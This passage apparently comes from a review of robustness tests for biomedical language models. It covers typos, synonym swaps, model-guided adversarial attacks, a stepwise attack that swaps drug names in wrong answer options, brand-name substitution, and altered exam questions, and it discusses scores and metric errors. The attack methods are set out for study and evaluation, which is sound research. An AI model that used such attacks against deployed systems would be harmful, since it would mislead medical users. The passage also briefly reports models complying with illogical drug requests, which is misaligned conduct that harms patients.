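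That explanation does not fit the NCBI-Disease result, where synonyms changed a similar share of the words, 8.6%, but lowered F1 by only 20.4 points, about half as much as the keyboard typos did. The effect of synonyms seems to depend heavily on which diseases a test set contains and which synonyms UMLS lists for them.

The chemical scores for the two kinds of typo also need caution. The 2020 study gives its PubMed-trained model an F1 of 70.8 with keyboard typos and 58.3 with swapped letters, but the 2021 study reverses the two figures for what appears to be the same model. BioBERT's scores on the chemicals in BC5CDR may contain a similar mix-up, because they are the only ones in the 2021 study in which a BERT-type model did better with keyboard typos than with swapped letters. Whether or not those scores were reversed, BioBERT lost between 19 and 31 points.

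Other models in the 2021 study offer a partial test of the word-piece explanation. BioELMo, an older biomedical model that builds each word from its characters, fell from 84.5 to 65.6 on diseases with keyboard typos, a much smaller drop than BioBERT's. A system that looked up whole words in a list of biomedical embeddings fell from 78.8 to 13.2. We would expect this order if unfamiliar pieces cause the drops, although the systems also differ in other ways. With swapped letters, however, BioELMo scored 48.2, hardly better than BioBERT's 47.3, so reading characters seems to help more with wrong letters than with letters in the wrong order.

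Synonyms can raise a model's score. In the 2020 study, the two BERT models also estimated how similar pairs of biomedical sentences were. Araujo and colleagues compared these estimates with human ratings using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the paired values fall exactly on a rising straight line. When they replaced medical terms with synonyms in one sentence of each pair, the correlation rose from 0.829 to 0.869 for the model trained on PubMed and from 0.832 to 0.844 for the one also trained on hospital notes. They suggest that some replacements happened to match the wording of the other sentence.

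The improvement is doubtful, though. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings instead of ratings, fell from 0.813 to 0.666 for the PubMed model and rose slightly for the other. Keyboard typos lowered both models' Pearson correlations, to 0.759 and 0.656.

### Model-guided attacks on biomedical models

Moradi and Samwald used model-guided attacks, rather than fixed sets of perturbed text, to test BioBERT, SciBERT, Bio-ClinicalBERT and BioMed-RoBERTa, a version of RoBERTa trained further on biomedical papers. HotFlip, DeepWordBug and TextBugger altered letters, while HotFlip, TextBugger and TextFooler replaced words. Altering letters lowered the average score across five tasks by 21.0 points, and replacing words lowered it by 18.9.

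The table gives averages for the four models. The scores are accuracy or F1, except for sentence similarity, where they are Pearson correlations multiplied by 100.

| Task | Test set | Original score | Drop with altered letters | Drop with replaced words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How a treatment relates to a disease | BioText | 90.8 | 21.0 | 18.1 |
| Natural language inference | MedNLI | 86.2 | 18.9 | 17.9 |
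| Similarity of clinical sentences | MedSTS | 87.3 | 19.8 | 17.8 |
| Role of a sentence in an abstract | PubMed-RCT | 92.0 | 25.2 | 22.8 |
| Question answering | PubMedQA | 82.5 | 20.1 | 17.9 |

The models hardly differed. With altered letters, their average drops ranged from 20.5 to 21.6 points. The drops varied a little more between tasks, and Moradi and Samwald suggest that simpler tasks, such as finding the role of a sentence, are easier to attack.

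Some of the errors are clear model failures. Human raters gave two sentences about a patient without shortness of breath a similarity score of 4.5 out of 5. After the attack introduced misspellings such as "shotrness" and "diffculty", BioBERT scored the pair 3, although a clinician could still read both sentences.

Other errors are more debatable. In one MedNLI item, the premise describes heart test results and the statement is "The patient has an acute STEMI" (a STEMI is a type of heart attack). The adversarial attack reworded the premise slightly and changed "acute" to "severe", and BioBERT classified the pair as neutral. Moradi and Samwald count this as an error because the original label was entailment. In medicine, however, "acute" means sudden in onset, while "severe" means serious. The test results may show a heart attack without showing that it is severe, so "neutral" is a reasonable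 answer. Such faulty synonyms may account for part of the 18.9-point drop.

TextFooler lowered accuracy far less on biomedical text than on general text, where Jin and colleagues had used it to cut BERT's accuracy on natural language inference to 4.0%. On MedNLI, it lowered BioBERT's accuracy only from 85.6% to 68.5%, and the average drop across all four models and five tasks was 17.9 points. Technical terms may have fewer synonyms for the attack to try. The medical version may also have had tighter limits. It rejected any altered text that a BioBERT-based similarity model rated too far from the original, so it could have run out of acceptable replacements sooner.

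Moradi and Samwald did not repeat their attacks on general text, so their results cannot separate these explanations. *Knowledge discovery from patient forums* (Dirkson, 2022) compared general and biomedical text more directly, using named entity recognition. Dirkson adapted TextFooler to replace the words around a name but not the name itself, and used the same similarity limits for both kinds of text. Of the names BERT had labelled correctly before the attack, it completely mislabelled 36.3% and 42.2% in two general test sets, compared with 38.8% in the biomedical set BC5CDR and 20.2% in NCBI-Disease, also biomedical. Biomedical text was not consistently harder to attack.

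This makes the settings of the attack a more likely explanation than the subject matter. The scores in Moradi and Samwald's study also support this. They lie between 59.5 and 78.7 after every attack on every task, even though the attacks work in quite different ways. The attacks that Morris and colleagues ran on a single film-review classifier had far more varied results. A common limit on the amount of editing could explain why the medical results are more uniform.

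Dirkson also replaced the names themselves, trying up to 50 others of the same type, such as "lorazepam" for "clonazepam", another epilepsy drug. For more than 99% of the names, at least one replacement fooled BioBERT. This could happen even to a fairly good model, because one with a 90% chance of recognising each new name, independently of the others, would get all fifty right only 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). The replacements that fooled BioBERT were usually rarer in the training data than the original names, which suggests that the model relies heavily on names it has already seen.

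### Misleading answer options

A generative model taking a multiple-choice exam has to know what the names mean as well as recognise them. Xian, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing biomedical knowledge robustness in large language models by query-efficient sampling attacks*, tested this by changing one drug or disease in a wrong answer option. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Software finds the drug or disease names in the answer options.
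2. From the wrong options, it picks the name closest in meaning to the one in the correct answer.
3. It replaces that name with another of the same type, drawn from a list of about 2,300 drugs or 9,800 diseases.
4. The model answers the altered question. If it gets the question wrong, the search ends. Otherwise, the software discards the replacement and draws another, up to a fixed number of attempts.

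The patient's details, the question and the correct answer stay the same throughout.

The draw in the third step is random but weighted. Let dⱼ be the distance between the correct answer and candidate name j, calculated as one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The probability of drawing that candidate is:

pⱼ = dⱼⁿ / Σᵢ dᵢⁿ

When n is 0, every name is equally likely. A negative n favours names close to the correct answer, and a positive n favours distant ones. With only two candidates, at distances of 0.2 and 0.8, setting n to −5 would give the nearer one a probability of 99.9%, and setting it to 5 would give the farther one the same probability.

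One MedQA question describes a 73-year-old man with chest pain on exertion. Flan-T5-large, a general model, correctly chose the option with metoprolol and a statin. Xian and colleagues then replaced metoprolol in one of the wrong options with N-acetylglucosamine, an amino sugar. The model switched to a third option, amlodipine and a statin, which they had not altered, even though the replacement should have made the question easier by making a wrong option less plausible.

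The table shows results on questions about diseases from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical exam questions. The success rate is the share of questions that a model answered correctly at first and wrongly after the change. MedAlpaca and Palmyra-Med are specialised models.

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Success rate, one random name (%) | Success rate, one weighted draw (%) | Success rate, up to eight weighted draws (%) |
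|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-xl (3 billion parameters) | 26.1 | 23.8 | 31.8 | 61.7 |
| Flan-UL2 (20 billion) | 40.8 | 15.7 | 25.5 | 49.5 |
| MedAlpaca (7 billion) | 43.6 | 13.5 | 18.1 | 41.7 |
| Palmyra-Med (20 billion) | 62.4 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 48.4 |

The attack's high success rates against Flan-T5-xl mean little because the model's original accuracy was about what guessing would give with four options. Many of its correct answers were probably luck, and almost any change to the questions might have changed them. Palmyra-Med is a better test because its original accuracy was 62.4%, which a success rate of 48.4% would reduce to about 32%. The attack worked less well on MedQA questions about drugs, with success rates of 31.4% against Palmyra-Med and 24.5% against MedAlpaca after up to eight attempts.

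The weighted figures are somewhat favourable to the attack, because Xian and colleagues tuned n to find the values that worked best. Another problem is that the software excludes only the correct answer from the list, so it could insert a related drug that would be an equally good choice.

Distant names mostly avoid this problem, and they often fooled models too. A few names, including N-acetylglucosamine and a radioactive imaging agent, recurred in successful attacks on all the models. Xian and colleagues suggest that an obscure name can mislead a model even when it has nothing to do with the question. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and the largest has 20 billion parameters, so the success rates may not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

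### Brand and generic drug names

Swapping a drug's generic name for its brand name should not change a model's answer. *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test of this called RABBITS. Patients often say Advil or Tylenol, while exam questions overwhelmingly use generic names such as ibuprofen.

The swaps needed a good deal of checking. Gallifant and colleagues began with RxNorm, a US database that links 2,271 generic names to 6,961 brands. They removed brands that are also ordinary words, such as "today" and "perform". Physicians found that many of the first replacements, which were made by software, no longer made sense. Some brands contained more than one drug, and others were skin preparations standing in for a drug that the patient received by injection. Names like insulin were ambiguous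 because they also refer to substances the body makes. After several rounds, the researchers had 525 pairs, each with a single brand name. Two physicians then reviewed the altered questions again and removed any that were still ambiguous. The final test has 378 questions from MedQA and 348 from MedMCQA.

Of 23 models tested in 2024, 21 scored lower with brand names, and the average drop was about 4 points. Llama-3-70B fell from 76.6% to 69.7%, Claude 3 Opus from 86.1% to 81.6% and GPT-4 from 92.0% to 89.4%. Two medically fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B lost 14 and 15 points, compared with 7 for the original model.

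Small differences between models are not reliable on a test of this size. GPT-4o lost 2.9 points, answering 7 fewer MedQA questions and 14 fewer MedMCQA questions correctly. Gemini 1 Pro gained 4.1 points. GPT-3.5 reportedly scored 97.3% on the original questions, well above GPT-4, which is hard to believe. The consistent direction of the change is better evidence than any single figure.

When Gallifant and colleagues asked the models directly to match brand and generic names, the larger open models and the commercial ones were more than 97% accurate, so not knowing the pairs cannot explain much of their drop in accuracy when names were swapped. The researchers suspect that the models had memorised test questions and did worse when the wording changed. In Dolma, a large public collection of training text, they found eight-token sequences matching 99% of the MedQA test questions and 34% of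 the MedMCQA ones.

The evidence for memorisation is weaker than it looks from these percentages. If memorisation were the main cause, the drops should have been larger on MedQA, where the overlap was greater, but they were larger on MedMCQA. OLMo, which was trained only on Dolma, scored 31.2% on the selected MedQA questions, not far above guessing, so the overlap evidently helped it little. Long exam questions also contain many stock phrases about patients and symptoms, so an eight-token match does not prove that the whole question was in the training data.

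Brand names are also much rarer than generic ones. In Dolma, the median generic name occurs 136,682 times and the median brand name 698 times. A model might correctly match a drug's brand and generic names but still have learned to associate most medical facts about the drug with only one of them.

In 2025, *When helpfulness backfires* reused the RABBITS drug pairs to study how models respond to illogical requests about drugs. The models often complied, even when they had the knowledge to recognise the mistake. A model that can match two drug names in a quiz may therefore not use that knowledge when responding to a request.

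### What newer models take from a drug's name

Many generic drug names have an ending that brand names lack, such as "-pril" or "-olol", which marks the drug's class. A model can use this ending to guess what the drug does. Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) describes a test for this kind of guessing in Olmo 3, an open language model. The model showed little sign of knowing anything specific about 51–59% of the drugs, and its answers about another 12–18% appeared to depend on parts of the name. Replacing metoprolol with the brand name Lopressor removes the "-olol", so lost clues may explain some of the drop in RABBITS, although Gallifant and colleagues did not test for this.

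*Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025) reports that language models rely too much on the names of Chinese drugs when identifying their ingredients. This can mislead a model when a drug's name does not describe its contents.

Another test replaces a drug's name with a description. *TxAgent* (2025) introduced an AI agent that uses outside tools to answer questions about treatment, and tested it on three altered copies of a drug benchmark. One copy used brand names, one used generic names and one used descriptions, which might cover what a drug treats, how it works and what it interacts with. The model first had to identify the drug, and if it identified the wrong one, its final answer was counted as wrong. TxAgent identified 60.1% of the drugs, GPT-4o 55.8% and Llama-3.1-70B 23.6%. Related drugs can have very similar descriptions, so some of these errors may reflect ambiguous text rather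 than a lack of drug knowledge.

New drugs are harder for models because their names cannot have appeared in the training data. *CLINIC* (2025) included drugs approved in 2025, after the models it tested had finished training. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate on these drugs, while medical models and small open models did poorly.

A new brand name can look much like a typo to a model that has not seen it before. Lu and colleagues ran into this problem in 2026 when they trained two BERT-type models to detect misspelled drug names, using names from RxNorm with artificial typos. BERTDrug did better on similar held-out examples, with an F1 of 85.9, but its F1 was 66.9 on real nursing-home entries that were not in its training data. The other model, which reads characters, did slightly better on the real entries, with an F1 of 69.6.

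Five detection methods, including both of these models, all misclassified the same 100 of the real entries. One was a misspelling they all missed, "Cyanocobalamine" for cyanocobalamin. The other 99 were correct names they all flagged as misspelled, and 73 of these were brand names, such as Veozah. GPT-4o did worse than the specialised models on 2,000 names from RxNorm, with an F1 of 72.1 against BERTDrug's 85.5, but it did best on most measures in a sample of 200 real entries.

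## Controlled edits to clinical trial and research statements

Typos, synonyms and brand names should not change the correct answer, so a model could pass tests that use only these edits by ignoring them. Other tests combine edits known to change the correct answer with edits known to preserve it. These tests can reveal both oversensitivity (changing an answer that should stay the same) and overstability (keeping an answer that should change).

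### Trial reports and edited statements

In *SemEval-2024 Task 2*, Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2024) introduced NLI4CT-P, a perturbed test set of this kind. They built it for SemEval, a workshop where teams submit systems to compete on the same language tasks. A system reads part of a breast cancer trial's report and decides whether it supports a statement (entailment) or not (contradiction). Unlike MedNLI, the task has no neutral label.

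The reports come from the public register ClinicalTrials.gov and have four sections: who could join the trial, the treatment, the results and the adverse events. Each statement is about one section, and some compare two trials.

Liu and Thoma (2024), in *FZI-WIM at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, give an example in which 53% of patients responded to a combination of two cancer drugs:

- Original: over 1/2 of the patients responded (entailment)
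- Reworded: over 50% responded (entailment)
- Changed: over 66% responded (contradiction)

The changed version also gives the dose of one drug as 1000 g instead of 1000 mg. A system could therefore reject the statement because of the absurd dose without checking the percentage.

Jullien and colleagues started with 500 statements, half of them entailed by the reports, and made 5,000 edited versions. They appended definitions directly and used ChatGPT for the other edits, with people correcting its errors. There are five types:

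- **Paraphrase** (1,500 versions): the same claim in different words.
- **Contradiction** (1,500): a rewording that conflicts with the report.
- **Numerical paraphrase** (224): the same quantity in another form, such as months converted to weeks.
- **Numerical contradiction** (276): a changed number or unit that makes the statement false.
- **Appended definition** (1,500): a dictionary definition of a medical term, added after the statement. This nearly doubles the average length.

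Half of the original statements were false, and contradiction edits leave them false. The correct answer therefore changes for only 864 of the 5,000 edited versions. Every change is from entailment to contradiction, so the test doesn't measure whether a system correctly changes its answer when a false statement becomes true.

### Faithfulness and consistency

Jullien and colleagues defined one score for each kind of failure. Let f(yᵢ) be the system's answer to an original statement and f(xᵢ) its answer to the edited version, with 1 for entailment and 0 for contradiction. Then:

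Faithfulness = (1/N) × Σᵢ |f(yᵢ) − f(xᵢ)|

Consistency = (1/M) × Σᵢ (1 − |f(yᵢ) − f(xᵢ)|)

Faithfulness is measured on the N edits that change the correct answer, only where the system answered the original statement correctly. For consistency, the measure uses the M edits that preserve the correct answer, whether or not the system's answers are right.

Suppose a report describes an eight-week treatment after which 10 of 40 patients had nausea. A system correctly answers "entailment" for "A quarter of the patients had nausea" but wrongly answers "contradiction" for "The treatment lasted eight weeks". It then receives six edited statements:

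| Edited statement | Correct answer | System's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 25% of the patients had nausea. | entailment | entailment |
| 2. A quarter of the patients had nausea. Nausea is an urge to vomit. | entailment | contradiction |
| 3. None of the patients had nausea. | contradiction | contradiction |
| 4. A third of the patients had nausea. | contradiction | entailment |
| 5. Patients received treatment for eight weeks. | entailment | contradiction |
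| 6. The treatment lasted ten weeks. | contradiction | contradiction |

Statements 1, 2 and 5 count towards consistency. The system kept its original answer for 1 and 5, so its consistency is 2/3, or 0.67, even though it was wrong about 5 both times. Statements 3 and 4 count towards faithfulness. The system changed its answer only for 3, so its faithfulness is 1/2, or 0.50. Statement 6 does not count because the system answered the original version incorrectly.

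The consistency scores first published for the competition were wrong. In an *Erratum*, the organisers explain that their code had measured accuracy on the meaning-preserving edits instead, which would give 1/3 rather than 2/3 in the toy example. They recalculated consistency for all 25 systems and stated that the other scores were unaffected.

The faithfulness scores appear to have a similar problem. *Edinburgh Clinical NLP at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Gema, Hong and colleagues, 2024) reports faithfulness for many models, and the scores match whole numbers out of 864. The formula should have excluded edits to statements that a model had originally misclassified, so the total should differ between models. The published scores are probably accuracy on all 864 meaning-changing edits. If so, a system that always answered "contradiction" would get a perfect faithfulness score.

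### Results of the shared task

The competition drew 106 registered participants, and Jullien and colleagues analysed the 25 systems that teams described in papers. The table shows a selection of these systems, with the corrected consistency scores and the F1 scores on the original statements.

| Team | Main model | F1 | Faithfulness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FZI-WIM | Mixtral-8x7B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
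| Lisbon | Mistral-7B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| NYCU-NLP | SOLAR | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Edinburgh | GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| BD-NLP | DeBERTa | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Puer | BioLinkBERT (specialised) | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| iML | SciFive (specialised) | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| Concordia | BART | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| T5-Medical | Medical T5 (specialised) | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.77 |

FZI-WIM tied for the best F1 but came only 15th in consistency. It changed its answer for about a quarter of the edited statements whose meaning was unchanged. NYCU-NLP scored 2 points lower on F1 but changed its answer for only about 11% of these statements. *NYCU-NLP at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Lee, Chiou and Lin, 2024) describes training that system on statements augmented with ChatGPT, which may have prepared it for this kind of edit.

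Concordia's system had the highest consistency and the lowest faithfulness because it answered "entailment" almost every time. Its F1 of 0.66 is close to the 0.67 that a system would score on the entailment label by always giving that answer, with a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%. The organisers describe their measure as macro-F1, which averages both labels and would be only 0.33 for such a system, so the published F1 scores seem to cover the entailment label alone.

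The correction also reverses one of the original findings. Jullien and colleagues had reported that systems were more faithful than consistent on average, and that only one reached a consistency of 0.8. With the corrected scores, average consistency is 0.78 and average faithfulness is about 0.69, and ten systems reach a consistency of 0.8.

### The edits that caused most errors

Liu and Thoma broke down the results for FZI-WIM by type of edit. What they call consistency is the uncorrected score, so it measures accuracy:

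| Edit | Versions | Should the answer change? | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appended definition | 1,500 | no | 57.2 |
| Numerical paraphrase | 224 | no | 72.3 |
| Paraphrase | 1,500 | no | 80.2 |
| Contradiction, original false | 750 | no | 84.4 |
| Contradiction, original true | 750 | yes | 89.9 |
| Numerical contradiction, original true | 114 | yes | 93.9 |
| Numerical contradiction, original false | 162 | no | 98.8 |

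Appended definitions hurt performance by far the most. In one of Liu and Thoma's examples, the added text defines a rare bladder tumour unrelated to the breast cancer trial. The FZI-WIM system generated ten chains of reasoning about the extended statement, and seven ended in "contradiction".

It is debatable whether this is a mistake. Jullien and colleagues treat the definitions as true and irrelevant, so they expect the answer to stay the same. But in the original statements, missing evidence counts against a claim, as Jullien, Valentino and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models*. For instance, if a statement mentions two groups of patients and the report's section describes no separate groups, the correct label is contradiction. A system that learned this rule could reasonably reject a statement that includes a tumour the report never mentions. Excluding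 the definitions would raise FZI-WIM's accuracy on meaning-preserving edits from 73% to 82%.

Numerical paraphrases give better evidence of a weakness, although some of them are faulty too. The FZI-WIM system was right about 81% of the 90 original statements and 72% of their 224 reworded versions. It got 34 reworded versions wrong after getting the original right. For half of these, at least one of its ten chains of reasoning was completely correct, so the system could do the conversion, but not reliably. Other errors came from inexact edits, such as converting 9 months to 36 weeks. Nine months is about 39 weeks, so rejecting that version is defensible.

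When the system wrote out its reasoning and a majority vote was used, instead of it giving only a label, its accuracy rose from 81.0% to 90.4% on meaning-changing edits but fell from 65.5% to 57.2% on appended definitions, which it should have ignored. This suggests that the system became more inclined to answer "contradiction", which helps on every meaning-changing edit. However, accuracy on paraphrases also rose slightly, from 78.1% to 80.2%, so the extra reasoning probably also brought some real improvement.

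### General and specialised entrants

The specialised models did poorly, especially on edits that changed a statement's meaning. The closest comparison is between two teams that fine-tuned BERT-type models without adding outside data. Puer used the biomedical model BioLinkBERT, and BD-NLP used the general model DeBERTa. DeBERTa did better on all three scores, with a faithfulness of 0.79 against 0.59.

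The other specialised entrants are harder to compare because SciFive and T5-Medical are much smaller than GPT-4 or Mixtral, and the T5-Medical team did not fine-tune its model for the task. Small general models also scored poorly. When Gema and colleagues tested Mistral-7B without fine-tuning or examples, its faithfulness was 0.13.

They also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Meditron. Its faithfulness of 0.956 was slightly higher than GPT-4's, but its F1 was only 0.198. On meaning-preserving edits, it was right 61.7% of the time. Always answering "contradiction" would have scored 61.5%, so Meditron had evidently learned to give that answer nearly every time. A general Llama-2 chat model of the same size, fine-tuned the same way, had an F1 of 0.61 and a faithfulness of 0.72. Medical pretraining did not help here, but the chat model had already learned to follow instructions, which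 could account for much of the difference.

### Newer models on clinical trial statements

The competition's organisers have since tested newer models in *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models*, but only on the original, unedited statements, so the results do not measure the models' faithfulness or consistency.

*The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2025) tests six models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on new items. Each item has two simpler companion statements that test whether a model knows the relevant fact and can tell when someone has applied it correctly. One item describes a patient with severe kidney disease who takes a dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, and includes the statement that the treatment will control blood sugar and protect the kidneys. The companion statements test whether a model can tell if that dose is dangerous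 for such a patient.

On average, the models judged 91.8% of the simpler statements correctly but only 25% of the main items. They gave mostly the same answers to the main items across ten attempts, which suggests that their errors have a systematic cause. Jullien and colleagues conclude that the models know the facts but cannot reliably reason with them.

Some of the expected answers are questionable, however. In one group of items, patients improve after taking a drug in a trial with no comparison group, and the statement claims that the drug works. The expected answer is "contradiction", which the paper defines as meaning that the report and the statement cannot both be true. But such a trial leaves open whether the drug works, so "neutral" would fit better. The test also has only ten items in each of four groups. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the 2025 models reason,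 and they cover none of the leading models of late 2026.

### Changing the topic of a research paper

Researchers can also change a paper's topic without changing how the study was done. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (Ming, Menke and colleagues, 2026) uses such edits to test a model that labels papers by type, such as randomised trial or case report. Systematic reviewers can use these labels to find relevant studies.

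The model was a fine-tuned version of SPECTER2, a BERT-type model for scientific papers, and chose from 61 labels. It read each paper's title, abstract and details such as its journal and keywords. Ming and colleagues began to suspect that it relied too much on topic when it failed to label an eye surgery study as a randomised trial, even though the abstract contained the words "randomized" and "prospective". A gradient analysis showed that much of the model's output depended on words about the topic.

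They used UMLS to replace terms for diseases, drugs, genes, body parts, places and bodily processes. In one sentence about case-control studies, the edits worked as follows:

- Synonym: "colorectal cancer" became "large intestine cancer".
- Different concept: "colorectal cancer" became "Malignant neoplasm of dome of urinary bladder stage IV".
- Different concept with noise: the program also deleted "Dietary" and "bladder stage".

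The second edit changes the sentence's meaning but not its correct label, because a case-control study of bladder cancer is still a case-control study. It therefore counts as meaning-preserving for this task.

The hardest version replaced every identified term with a different concept and added random deletions, insertions or swaps of words. These edits lowered F1 from 66.8 to 57.3 on 33,205 test papers. Recall fell from 65.8% to 51.3%, while precision fell only from 67.7% to 64.9%, so the model mainly missed labels rather than adding wrong ones. The model lost 25.4% of the labels it had originally got right. That loss alone would have lowered recall to 49.1%, so the model must also have found some correct labels it had missed before.

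F1 fell by 19.2 points for randomised trials in humans, one of the larger drops. It fell by 10.2 points for case-control studies and changed little for cohort studies and meta-analyses. A reviewer who relied on the labels to find randomised trials could miss relevant papers on unfamiliar topics.

The size of these drops is hard to interpret because the random noise can delete any word, including one like "randomized" that identifies the study's design. Errors caused by deleting that evidence should not count against the model. Milder edits are a fairer test, and they also lowered scores. Substituting different concepts lowered them more than substituting synonyms. Ming and colleagues reduced the overall drop to 6.7 points by hiding topical terms in half of the training papers.

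The test has no edits that should change the label, such as replacing "randomized" with "observational". It can therefore show that a model relies too much on topic, but not whether the model would detect a change in the study's design.

### Negated scientific claims

Researchers who build fact-checking systems need false claims as well as true ones, so they already produce edits that should reverse the answer. *SciClaimHunt* (2025) describes several ways to turn true claims in research papers into false ones. One is to show Llama eight examples and ask it to write the opposite of a claim. Another is to change the numbers in a claim. Both produce the pairs that a faithfulness test requires, in which the same paper supports one claim and refutes the other.

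A third method pairs a true claim with a different paper and treats the claim as refuted by that paper. This is less suitable because a paper about another subject usually contains no evidence for or against the claim. A model that correctly answered "not enough information" would be marked wrong.

Negated claims can also be too easy to spot, as the giveaway wording in MedNLI shows. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) presents KBIN, a method that produces more convincing false claims than earlier techniques. KBIN is mainly meant to supply training data for fact-checking systems, but convincing negations would also make a better test, since a model would have to compare the claim with the evidence.

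## Altered medical exam questions

Most tests of generative medical models now start from exam questions, usually from MedQA. Researchers change the answer options, add text to the question, or challenge the model's answer.

The MedQA question about the 27-year-old man with pain when urinating after unprotected sex on a trip can illustrate each method. The correct answer is *Chlamydia trachomatis*, and the wrong options include lupus and tuberculosis. Tuberculosis is tempting because it can also cause his main laboratory finding, white blood cells in urine that grows nothing on an ordinary culture, but it is much less likely in this patient. The altered versions of his question are invented examples, but all the results come from the studies' own questions.

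### Removing the correct option

In one altered version, "None of the other answers" replaces "*Chlamydia trachomatis*". The man still has the same disease, so a model that recognises it should reject the three remaining options. A model that only looks for the best fit may choose tuberculosis.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made this change to 100 MedQA questions. A clinician checked each one and confirmed that "None of the other answers" was correct in 68 of them. Six models then answered both versions of these 68 questions, reasoning step by step:

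| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Accuracy with the correct option replaced (%) | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6 | 83.8 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6 | 79.4 | 16.2 |
| GPT-4o | 88.2 | 61.8 | 26.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.6 | 58.8 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85.3 | 48.5 | 36.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9 | 42.6 | 38.2 |

The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least accuracy. Llama-3.3-70B went from 55 correct answers to 29, a relative drop of 47%. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasoned about the patient would do equally well on both versions of the questions, so the drops suggest that the models rely partly on familiar patterns.

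The article is inconsistent about three models. According to its text, GPT-4o lost 18 questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 23 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 25, but the numbering in its results table gives 18 to Claude, 23 to Gemini and 25 to GPT-4o. The figures above follow the text, which matches Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers*, a press notice about the study.

The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop is wide, from 2.7 to 18.9 points. All twelve interval limits in the article are multiples of 1/74, which suggests that Bedi and colleagues calculated them on a slightly larger set of questions.

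### One question in seven forms

Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, asked 11 models the same questions in seven forms. They used 1,259 questions from MedQA, 1,000 from MedMCQA and 895 from the medical parts of MMLU, a general exam benchmark. For the man with chlamydia, the forms would look like this:

| Form | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Standard | The original question with options A to D |
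| Fixed position | The same options, with chlamydia always in position D |
| No labels | The options without letters |
| Roman numerals | The options numbered I to IV |
| Select incorrect | An instruction to pick the three wrong options |
| None provided | "None of the provided options" in place of chlamydia |
| Open answer | No options, only "What is the most likely cause of this man's symptoms?" |

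Position D is the least common place for the correct answer in MedQA and MedMCQA, so the fixed-position form, which always puts the answer there, disadvantages any model that has learned to favour the earlier letters.

For the open-ended form, GPT-4.1 rewrote the final sentence of each question, and Cocchieri and colleagues dropped questions that made no sense without the answer options. One language model matched free-text answers to the options, and a second judged the answers that matched none. A medical expert reviewed 200 of the second model's decisions and found about 81% fully correct. At most 10% of the answers in any dataset needed this second step, so its errors should have a small effect.

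ReMedQA has two main scores. For N questions:

ReAcc = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[all seven answers to question i are right]

ReCon = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[all seven answers to question i are the same]

ReAcc is the all-variants accuracy. To compare answers across forms, Cocchieri and colleagues map each answer back to one of the original options. For example, choosing "None of the provided options" counts as choosing chlamydia, because it replaced that option. A model that answers "tuberculosis" in all seven forms adds to ReCon but not to ReAcc. A model that picks chlamydia in six forms and tuberculosis in the one where chlamydia is missing gets no credit on either score.

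These are some of the results on MedQA, in percent:

| Model | Standard | Open answer | None provided | ReAcc | ReCon | ReAcc without "None provided" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 94.4 | 90.1 | 72.4 | 65.9 | 68.2 | 81.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.8 | 89.6 | 73.0 | 62.4 | 67.6 | 74.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.4 | 88.5 | 58.1 | 47.6 | 50.7 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.1 | 83.1 | 41.7 | 34.0 | 37.9 | 61.0 |
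| MedGemma 4B | 65.7 | 73.0 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 26.5 |

A model's ReAcc cannot exceed its accuracy on its hardest form, which for all of these models is "None provided". GPT-5-mini scored between 90.1% and 94.5% on each of the other six forms, but its ReAcc without "None provided" is 12.5 points below its standard score because it missed different questions in different forms. Adding "None provided" lowers its ReAcc by another 16 points.

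MedGemma 4B almost never chose "None of the provided options", even though it was prompted to do so if no other option was correct. It and the other small models did better with no options than with the standard four. Plausible wrong options seem to make these models miss some questions they could otherwise answer correctly.

MedMCQA was harder for every large model. GPT-5-mini scored 82.5% on its standard form, but its ReAcc was only 39.1%.

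The scores may understate what the models can do. Cocchieri and colleagues asked each form only once, so ordinary variation between runs counts against a model. They also limited reasoning to save money. And if a question has a second defensible answer among the remaining options, a model that chooses it is marked wrong because the expected answer is "None provided". Many of the altered questions that Bedi's clinician rejected may have had this problem.

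Cocchieri and colleagues also gave three models the answer options without the question. On MedQA, GPT-5-mini chose the right option 44.1% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. It may have recognised some sets of options from training or worked out which option the others were written to resemble. Cocchieri and colleagues take its ReAcc of only 1.9% in this test as a sign that such shortcuts are fragile. However, a model cannot detect that the correct option is missing without seeing the question, and GPT-5-mini's score of 3.5% on "None provided" is enough by itself to keep its ReAcc close to zero.

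### Newer models and missing answers

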